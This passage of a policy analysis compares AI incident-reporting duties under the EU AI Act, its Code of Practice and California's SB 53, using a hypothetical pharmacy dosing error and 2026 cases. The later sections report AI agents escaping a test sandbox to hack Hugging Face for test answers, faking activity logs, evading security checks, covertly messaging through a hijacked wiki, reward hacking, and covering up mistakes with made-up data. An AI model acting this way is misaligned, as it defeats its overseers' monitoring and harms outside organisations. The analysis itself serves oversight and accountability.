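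The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on matters such as public health and fundamental rights. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the series of companies between the developer and the user, as a harmful tendency in a shared model does.

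In practice, the test depends mostly on computing power. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This threshold is a tenth of California's. The Commission can also designate other models, and only the Commission can enforce these rules against model developers.

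The duty has applied since August 2, 2025 to models released on or after that date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers of older models generally have until August 2, 2027, so a model that many businesses adopted in 2024 may not be covered yet. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

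It is less clear whether the duty covers models that a developer has not yet released. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market. But Recital 115, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. A Commission official quoted in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, from the Italian site Punto Informatico, said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico expects developers to challenge that reading.

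### Four kinds of harm

Under the Act, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes:

- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". One victim is enough. The Commission's draft guidance on a related duty, Article 73, counts life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, a hospital stay, and treatment to prevent any of these, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).
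- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. A short power cut that engineers can reverse probably would not count.
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". This requires a breach of a legal obligation, such as a ban on discrimination in hiring, so an unfair or offensive reply is not enough by itself.
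- "serious harm to property or the environment". The Act gives no minimum amount, unlike SB 53 with its $1 billion.

DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about this.

The definition depends on what happened to people or property, regardless of whether the model deceived anyone or escaped control. It also refers to an AI "system", whereas Article 55 is about models. The pharmacy's chat assistant is a system built on someone else's model. If a child goes to hospital after the assistant gives an adult dose, the model's developer may therefore have to report harm from a product it has never seen.

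### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" allows, but the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI have signed the chapter, according to Kodama and Chen. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, also named Amazon and Microsoft. Meta declined to sign. It has the same duty under Article 55 but must show compliance by other adequate means, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. The Commission might well treat the Code's deadlines as a guide to what "undue delay" means for Meta too.

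To find incidents, signatories must check sources beyond their own logs, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell deployers, users and companies that modify the model about any direct channels for reporting to the developer or the authorities. The Code suggests other methods, including anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties. SB 53 requires only that a developer publish a way to contact it.

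The Code also contains a limited safe harbour for outside testers. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and must not retaliate against them for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. A signatory normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, which would keep a researcher from waiting indefinitely for a fix. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the access is meant for studying systemic risks, so the researcher with 60,000 dosing questions might not qualify.

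**The first report.** The deadline depends on the harm.

| Harm | Days to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | An AI agent damages a power station's control equipment beyond repair |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 | Someone steals the model's weights, or the model copies them out itself |
| Death of a person | 10 | A child dies after a pharmacy's assistant gives the wrong dose |
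| Serious harm to physical or mental health, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 | A child spends a night in hospital after the wrong dose |

The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances. The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. A hospital might learn that the father used a pharmacy's assistant but not which model wrote the reply. The developer's 15 days would not start until it learned that the model was its own.

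Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved and keep its records for at least five years.

For an incident to count as resolved, the signatory must have taken corrective measures to remedy the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce related systemic risks. The Code does not explicitly require the behaviour to be gone. A developer could perhaps call the dosing incident resolved after adding an instruction to ask for the child's weight, even though the tendency would remain in products without the instruction. If the AI Office takes a stricter view, a diffuse behaviour could keep an incident open for months. A repair that took as long as OpenAI's search for the source of its goblins would require several updates.

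### The Commission's template

The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form's fields follow the nine items in the Code. The right-hand column below shows what a developer might enter for the dosing error.

| Field | Example |
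|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or the best estimate | Began with the June update and has not ended |
| 2. The harm, and the victim or affected group | One child in hospital; other children whose parents use pharmacy assistants |
| 3. The chain of events | A father left out his child's weight, received an adult dose and gave it |
| 4. The model involved | The model's name and version |
| 5. The material showing the model's involvement | The pharmacy's log of the conversation |
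| 6. What the developer has done or will do | Added an instruction to ask for the child's weight |
| 7. What it recommends that the authorities do | Warn other pharmacies |
| 8. A root cause analysis, with the model's replies, the inputs and any safeguards that failed | Not yet known |
| 9. Patterns found in monitoring, including data on near misses | Three wrong doses in 9,000 conversations |

The initial report needs only the first seven. If the developer doesn't have some of the information yet, it must record that in the report. This suits diffuse behaviours because the developer can report the harm before it understands the cause.

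The form suits shared models better than the minimum contents of California's form, which do not include the model's name. Field 9 is particularly useful because it can turn one injury into evidence about a rate. But the form has no field for which other products use the model or how many people they serve, so a developer could complete it as if the pharmacy were its only customer. In its guide to the form, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal also expected a field to mark each report as initial, intermediate or final.

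The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal reports that the Commission takes the same position. The guide compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which notifying the authorities does not automatically lead to penalties, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The statement doesn't rule out an AI Office fine for whatever caused the incident, or stop an injured customer who obtains the developer's root cause analysis from using it in a lawsuit. The AI Office has to keep the reports confidential, which should reduce the risk of such use.

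### Cybersecurity breaches

The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, according to Fischer and Presta, although a stolen model is not one of the four outcomes in the Act. This is likely in part because Article 55 also requires developers to protect these models and the infrastructure that runs them. A thief with the weights can remove a model's safeguards and run it where the developer can't see what it does, so waiting for an injury before reporting the theft may be too late. SB 53, by contrast, covers stolen weights only when a death or injury results.

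The guidelines are not binding. *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that they set out how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it. A developer that ignores them therefore risks enforcement action by the AI Office. But if the Commission fined a developer for failing to report a theft, the developer could argue in court that nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and nothing else on the Act's list happened. The court would not have to accept the Commission's interpretation.

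The Code's five-day deadline doesn't settle whether developers must report a breach, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions if the two conflict. The Commission could still argue that a breach caused serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't specify whether that includes stolen data or the cost of repairing a hacked system.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. But Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably did not cover the attack.

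### A separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act sets another reporting duty, for "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring and credit scoring. It applies to the company that puts such a system on the market under its own name, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. That company could be a business building on someone else's model. The company reports to a national market surveillance authority instead of the AI Office.

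For a shared model, Article 73 would place a reporting duty on the business closest to the harm, which California's law does not. If an employer's recruitment software ran on a shared model and caused harm, the software company would report it to its national authority, and the model's developer might also have to report it to the AI Office. The pharmacy's assistant is a harder case because Article 73 would apply only if the assistant counts as high-risk, for example as part of a medical device.

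Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, has since postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to Wilson Sonsini. Article 73 reports will therefore be of little help before those dates.

The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. The guidance does not cover Article 55, but it is the most detailed official interpretation of "serious incident", a term both articles use. Developers and the AI Office may draw on it for Article 55 but are not required to.

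### When does thinly spread harm become an incident?

In the EU, whether a developer must report harm to health depends on how badly each person is hurt. If the thousand pharmacies with the dosing error were all in the EU and the error sent 73 children a year to hospital, SB 53 would probably not require a report. Under the EU definition, the first child's hospital stay would be a serious incident, and the developer would have 15 days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

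About three more children would go to hospital before the deadline, the next of them about five days after the first. The Code lets a signatory include similar incidents in its reports on the first one if they "occur within the reporting timelines". If those timelines run until the final report, the developer can keep one file open for the flaw and add five or six children to it every four weeks. If they end after the first 15 days, it must keep opening new files for later cases. The first reading seems more useful, because it would send all the cases to the same official.

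This assumes the developer hears about every case. If it hears about one in 50, it will learn of one or two children a year, and may not recognise that they have anything in common.

A developer could also object that one hospital stay has nothing to do with systemic risk. This objection has some force, because signatories should interpret the Code's measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing such risks. But Article 55(1)(c) refers simply to "serious incidents", and the Act's definition does not mention systemic risk. The objection is also weaker when the injury comes from a flaw in a model that a thousand pharmacies use.

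Reporting works in much the same way for flattery. The Code explicitly covers mental health, so a developer should report it if a user is hospitalized after a model encouraged his delusions. Kodama and Chen also list harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, a category that SB 53 lacks. Unintended flattery may not count as manipulation, however. If a user lost his savings after a month of encouragement from a model, the developer would have to decide whether losing money is "serious harm to property".

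If an update makes ten million people slightly more anxious, and none of them badly enough to need treatment, there is no serious incident under the EU's definition. The definition refers to serious harm to "a person's health" and has no rule for adding up small harms. The Commission's draft says the EU wants to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's work wherever possible, and the OECD's definition of an incident includes a series of events. That could help an official treat many serious injuries as one incident, but it would not make many mild harms count as a serious one.

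The European Commission's draft guidance would require developers to report infringements of fundamental rights only when they significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale, according to the law firm A&O Shearman in *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Under that test, a developer would not have to report a single rejected applicant's case alone, but could have to report a small bias in a shared model.

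Suppose a model that ranks CVs lowers older applicants' chance of an interview from 25% to 24%. An employer with 400 older applicants would interview about 96 of them instead of 100. Chance typically moves that number by about nine, so the employer would not notice the bias. Across 1,000 such employers, about 4,000 people would lose an interview, almost 15 times the difference that chance typically produces. If the bias broke discrimination law, it would be a strong candidate for a large-scale infringement. But each employer knows only its own results, and the developer usually doesn't know who got an interview.

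Article 73 also covers "widespread infringements", which include harm to people's collective interests in at least three member states. This category fits diffuse behaviour better than anything in Article 55, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

### How certain must the developer be that its model was the cause?

The Act covers harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", which includes cases where a person acts on the model's reply before the injury occurs. The draft guidance gives the example of a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only after a clinician acts on it, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). By the same reasoning, the model still indirectly causes the harm when the father gives his child the wrong dose.

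The Code also lowers the standard of proof. A signatory must report if it has established that its model led to the harm, or if it suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". The Code doesn't define that phrase, but the dosing case should easily meet the standard because the log contains the wrong dose and the child received it.

Harm from flattery is much harder to attribute, because people also have mental health crises for other reasons. Suppose that 2,000 of a model's users are hospitalized in such a crisis in an ordinary month, and that the number rises to 2,500 after an update. Chance alone typically changes the number by about 45, so if nothing else changed that month, the update almost certainly caused the increase. But about 2,000 of the 2,500 patients would have been hospitalized anyway. Without further evidence, the chance that the update caused any particular patient's crisis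 is 500 in 2,500, or 20%.

If the developer asks of each case whether its model was likely to have caused it, it could answer no for all 2,500 cases and report nothing, even though the model had put about 500 people in hospital. Treating the increase as one incident would give the right answer. The template allows this, since field 2 accepts an "affected group" and field 9 calls for patterns, but neither the Act nor the Code requires it.

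Critics raised a similar objection to the draft guidance on Article 73 in a submission to the Commission, described in Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*. They argued that the guidance focuses on single occurrences with a single cause and misses harm that accumulates over many events. They were mainly worried about several AI systems affecting one another, but the guidance also misses harm that accumulates when a single model talks to millions of people.

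A developer also wouldn't normally have the hospital figures in this example. It would more likely see a rise in conversations where users seem to be in crisis, plus a few complaints from families. TNW found no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour that has caused no demonstrated harm. Near misses don't need their own report either, although under the Code they can lead a signatory to reassess its safety framework. So the developer's duty to report the flattery might begin only when a family, a doctor or a journalist connected one patient's records with the conversations on his phone.

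## Did the rules catch the incidents of 2026?

The rules mostly didn't catch the incidents. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged that their AI agents had broken into or misused other organisations' computer systems. A California official concluded that the most serious case fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI reported two cases to the European Commission, which won't say when it received one of the reports. The public mostly learned of the cases from victims, outside researchers, journalists or the companies' own announcements.

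The table gives the dates of the main cases, all in 2026. A dash means that none of the cited accounts gives a date.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to the affected party | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face by July 16; OpenAI on July 19–20 | July 20 | Law enforcement and the AI Office, — | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI on July 21, 10 days after the break-in began |
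| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | Two months in the spring, including part of May | Outside researchers, — | — | European Commission, date withheld | Press on September 4; OpenAI on September 5, more than three months after May |
| OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | — | OpenAI, — | About a month after detection | The Australian government was the affected party | By September 23 |
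| Anthropic's Claude at three organisations | During tests dating back to April | — | — | — | July 30, at least three months after the earliest tests |
| Anthropic's visa applications and false tip to Philadelphia police | May to August for the visa applications | — | — | — | First half of October, at least four months after the first application |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | — | — | — | — | Nearly two months later |

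### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and several company credentials. Hugging Face had stopped the attack and told law enforcement, but didn't know which model was behind it.

The OpenAI agents got out of an isolated environment and onto the internet during a test of their hacking skills, with the usual safeguards switched off. They went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

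On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's post, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found one of OpenAI's server names. By comparing their findings, the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on July 21.

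Measured from July 20, when OpenAI made the connection, this was fast. It looks much slower when measured from the earlier signs.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or could have read | Days before OpenAI told Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission | 55 |
| June 27 | An alert from a monitoring tool, after which on-call staff let the test continue | 23 |
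| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software | 15 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's public account of an attack by AI agents | 4 |
| July 19 | The alert that led to the discovery | 1 |

OpenAI might have had something to report in May, before the July attack on Hugging Face. On May 26, other agents used Hugging Face users' credentials, which were publicly exposed online, to write to the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

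The agents had exploited a flaw in software made by another company, JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6, a day after its responders found the damage, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The established route for reporting software flaws worked within a day, but nobody outside OpenAI heard about the agents' behaviour for another two weeks. OpenAI attributes part of this delay to its internal communication. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

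OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour, but their work doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited the review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or dealt with the problem.

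### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 was the only state law of its kind in force at the time. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

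Snow's view is easy to follow on the three grounds that require actual harm, but harder to follow on deception of the developer. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. METR and Redwood published these findings on August 26, more than two weeks after Snow spoke.

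KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as another reason that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the act excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

Snow's conclusion has better support in another part of the deception clause, which says the deception must also show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe on the scale that the act describes. OpenAI could argue that agents looking for the answers to a test came nowhere near such a catastrophe. A critic could reply that the clause concerns risk, and that agents able to breach a technology company might do much worse to a hospital network. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered SB 53 or the similar laws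 in New York and Illinois.

The developer answers this question first, and in private. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The breaches that Anthropic and Meta disclosed this summer also fell outside California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout by the end of November had clearly met the law's definition. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from January 2027, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have brought these cases to officials any sooner.

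Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong. He also told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI opposed that bill but now wants SB 53 to cover models under training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

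State officials used other powers instead. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in August. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and by mid-November the state was suing OpenAI over the hack, as Lecher reported in *OpenAI lawsuit* (2026). Officials can get far more detail with these powers than from the four items on California's incident form, but they used them only after the companies had made the attack public.

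### Cases that took longer to come out

OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. According to TNW, outside researchers discovered the activity, which none of the monitoring in place had caught. Reuters linked the wiki to OpenAI on September 4, and OpenAI confirmed the link the next day. Reuters found that the company's leadership had known for weeks.

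OpenAI called the case misalignment, meaning that the agents had acted against their developer's intentions, and said it was past time for the industry to agree on standards for reporting such events. The laws set thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, but nobody had agreed what a company should do when agents misbehave without causing measurable harm. On September 16, OpenAI said it would now investigate and report misalignment, and disclosed six examples, according to Mother Jones.

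The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse in the Australian case, where OpenAI knew whose system its agent had breached. It waited about a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. Press coverage had begun by September 23, so OpenAI had probably known since late August at the latest. In its apology, it admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

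Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act would have helped Australia. Developers report to California officials under the first and to EU officials under the second, and neither law requires them to tell another country's government when their model has entered that country's systems.

By contrast, OpenAI published preliminary findings on the Hugging Face attack a day after making the connection. It had good reason to move fast, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and had OpenAI's server name in its files. OpenAI confirmed the wiki case a day after the Reuters report. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. In all three cases, the developer spoke publicly once someone else had the story. Three cases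 are a small sample, and severity may also explain some of the difference in timing, since the Hugging Face attack was the worst. Still, the pattern suggests that a developer is least likely to speak early when no one else knows.

Anthropic's disclosure of July 30 is the main exception, because the only outside pressure seems to have been the attention to OpenAI's case nine days earlier. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April. *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, reports that Anthropic blamed a configuration error at Irregular, a company running the tests with it. Claude was supposed to work in a simulated environment but had real internet access. It got into the organisations' systems by fairly simple means,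 such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic later published a detailed report on the cases.

The Anthropic and Google cases both began in tests that involved an outside company. A testing company has no duty under SB 53 to tell Cal OES what it sees. In the EU, the Code's deadlines don't count the time a testing company takes to notice a break-in or tell the developer, even if that takes weeks.

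In October, Anthropic disclosed the State Department visa applications and the model's tip to Philadelphia police about a killing that never happened. SB 53 did not cover either act because nobody had been injured and nothing suggested a catastrophe. The federal guidance asking companies to notify affected parties came out on October 16, after the disclosure. Even if Anthropic submitted the last application on August 31, it published the case more than a month later.

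Criminal law offers little help with any of these cases. The main US law on hacking requires proof that the attacker entered a computer intentionally. Fischer and Presta point out that when an agent acts on its own, there is no clear person to hold responsible.

### What OpenAI told Brussels

The European Union's AI law is the only one known to have led to a report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack and later sent the Commission an incident report on the German wiki.

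Accounts differ on what the Hugging Face filing was. Fischer and Presta describe it as a report of the incident. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, describes documents that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over voluntarily. TNW calls the wiki report the first serious incident report since the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2. All three could be correct if OpenAI sent its Hugging Face material before that date, or sent it without calling it a serious incident report.

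The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. If that deadline applied to Hugging Face, it ran out on July 25, five days after OpenAI learned that its models were probably involved.

For the wiki incident, the reporting period would have started when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, and its leaders knew weeks before September 5. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that the Commission had received the report but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. He added that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

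Even so, the Commission would have trouble proving that the wiki report was late. Nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so OpenAI may have had no clear duty to report the incident.

The AI Office was not satisfied with the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided, and it sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed such requests in speeches on October 9 and 14 but didn't name the recipients. She said the first ones had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

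Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. According to KultureGeek, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that the companies replied on November 24, more than four months after the Hugging Face attack ended.

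The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 4, although several accounts already describe this as an investigation. Bloomberg reported that day that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Do the EU rules reach a model under test?

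Both companies could argue that the AI Act did not apply because the models were being tested. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act applies to models that escape a testing environment. Constantin summarises the view of lawyers who think the Act's research exemption covers testing.

The objection is strongest for the Hugging Face attack. Article 55 applies to models on the market and, as The Next Web points out, the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never released.

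But GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. OpenAI's report describes them taking rows from a private dataset and putting them into a public one. OpenAI's first notice contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. If so, the Commission could argue that a model covered by Article 55 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could answer that the copy under test, with its safeguards switched off, was not the product it sold. The Act doesn't say clearly whether a test copy like this counts as the model on the market.

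The Commission could also pursue a company for poor precautions, which may be easier because it wouldn't have to prove that the break-in was a "serious incident". Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from developing a model. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

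In future cases, a developer's lawyers can argue against filing a report on the grounds that the model was still under test or that the harm was not on the Act's list. The Commission's officials might disagree, but they would first have to learn of the incident from someone else.

### Did any of this reach ordinary users?

OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data. None of the cases resembles a pharmacy assistant that gives the wrong dose to customers in many places. These cases are better evidence about the reporting rules than about how harm spreads through a shared model.

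The incidents were also fairly easy to notice. The break-in at Hugging Face happened on a specific date and left traces on a server, and the company had security staff and its own AI tools to look for them. By contrast, a wrong dose leaves one line in a chat log that the pharmacy may never read. Even the wiki was found by outside researchers, after the agents had been posting to it for two months. If developers and officials missed activity on that scale, they would probably find it much harder to notice a small change in how often a model gives dangerous advice.

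The cause of the Hugging Face attack does resemble a diffuse behaviour. OpenAI found that, in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work. Training sometimes rewarded them for this, as it had once rewarded mentions of goblins. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward.

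A deployer would want to know whether the models it buys have the same tendency, and OpenAI has a partial answer. In its hacking test, models compromised the surrounding infrastructure less often when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions, in some cases at least 100 times less often. OpenAI also found that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions at Hugging Face. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, but they are reassuring for people who use ChatGPT.

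The improvement is less reassuring for a business that connects to a model through the API, because it came from the protections around the model. The pharmacy's software would send its own instructions and might have no review system. If the pharmacy let its assistant order stock or change records, it would need to ask the developer how the model behaves without ChatGPT's protections.

The number of public cases is a poor guide to how common such behaviour is. Axios, as relayed by Mother Jones, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors or safeguards. Most are not public, and none that the sources mentioned is known to have caused tangible harm. The figure comes from unnamed sources and could include both trivial and serious events. Both companies look for this behaviour, so a developer that reports no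 incidents may not be looking for them.

In some of the six examples that OpenAI disclosed on September 16, its models had covered up mistakes and made up data. These failures are closer to everyday use than any of the break-ins. An assistant that did this with a pharmacy's stock records could leave the pharmacy without a medicine that its system showed as available. SB 53 would not require the developer to report that, and the EU AI Act would require it only if a customer suffered serious harm.

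## What does confidentiality protect, and what does it cost?

Even when a developer tells officials about a failure, the people who use the model may never hear of it. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki but wouldn't say when. Officials have good reasons to keep parts of a report confidential, but withholding some parts harms the public much more than withholding others.

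Confidentiality can hide from the public who sent a report, what it contains and which company it concerns. Suppose the researcher with the 60,000 dosing questions sends her findings to an official. Withholding her name doesn't harm the pharmacies, and withholding her data does them little harm as long as somebody tells them to ask for the child's weight. But if the official withholds the developer's name, a pharmacy can't tell whether its own assistant has the flaw.

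These secrets are harder to separate when a developer reports on its own model, because naming the model also identifies the sender.

### What the law keeps secret

| | California's SB 53 | Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Voluntary reports to US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent the report | Exempt from public-records requests | No specific rule | A privacy exemption can cover a person's name but not a company's |
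| What it contains | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets, investigations and security | An exemption covers confidential business information |
| Which company it concerns | Exempt, and the state's annual summary is anonymous | No specific rule, and officials may issue warnings | No specific rule |

California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone ask to see a state agency's documents. The exemption for SB 53 reports allows Cal OES to refuse such requests, but doesn't forbid it to disclose the reports. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES and the Attorney General may also send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but deployers are not on the list. Before sending a report, either office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's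 own cybersecurity.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies train frontier models that this report will be hard to make both anonymous and useful. If it described an AI agent that left a test and attacked another company's servers, anyone who followed the news could guess the developer, but a pharmacy would learn nothing from a mention of "one loss-of-control incident". The first edition may have few incidents to anonymize, since Fischer and Presta found that no breakout by the end of November had clearly met the law's definition.

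Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including the serious incident reports that developers file under Article 55. It protects trade secrets, source code, inspections and investigations, and national security, among other interests. The date OpenAI sent its wiki report is hardly a trade secret, but the Commission could argue that revealing the date would harm its inquiry.

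Article 78 also leaves officials free to issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore tell pharmacies which model gives the wrong dose while keeping the developer's root cause analysis confidential, but the article doesn't require it to warn them.

No US law specifically covers the confidentiality of voluntary AI failure reports to federal agencies. Anyone can request federal documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court read that exemption to cover information that a company customarily and actually keeps private. A root cause analysis would probably qualify, but the bare fact that a company had reported an incident might not. Reports to the NSA are much harder to obtain, because a 1959 law lets the agency withhold almost anything about its own activities.

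Some reports have stronger protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts "cyber threat indicators" from FOIA and shields companies from lawsuits over sharing them. But *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a November 12 Reuters story carried by CNA, reported that the act was due to expire in December. Even if Congress renews it, the act would not cover a report of a wrong dose, because that is not a cyber threat.

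An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would protect AI companies that want to coordinate a delay or limit because of an AI security risk, provided they first notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It would exempt their notices from FOIA, restrict how officials could use them and give the companies a defence in court. The amendment is only a proposal, and it would not cover ordinary incident reports.

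### Candour and its price

The main argument for confidentiality is that without it, companies will leave out the details that make a report useful. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need those facts to prevent similar failures, but a plaintiff or prosecutor would want them too. The federal guidance of October 2026 increases this tension by asking companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and write root cause analyses.

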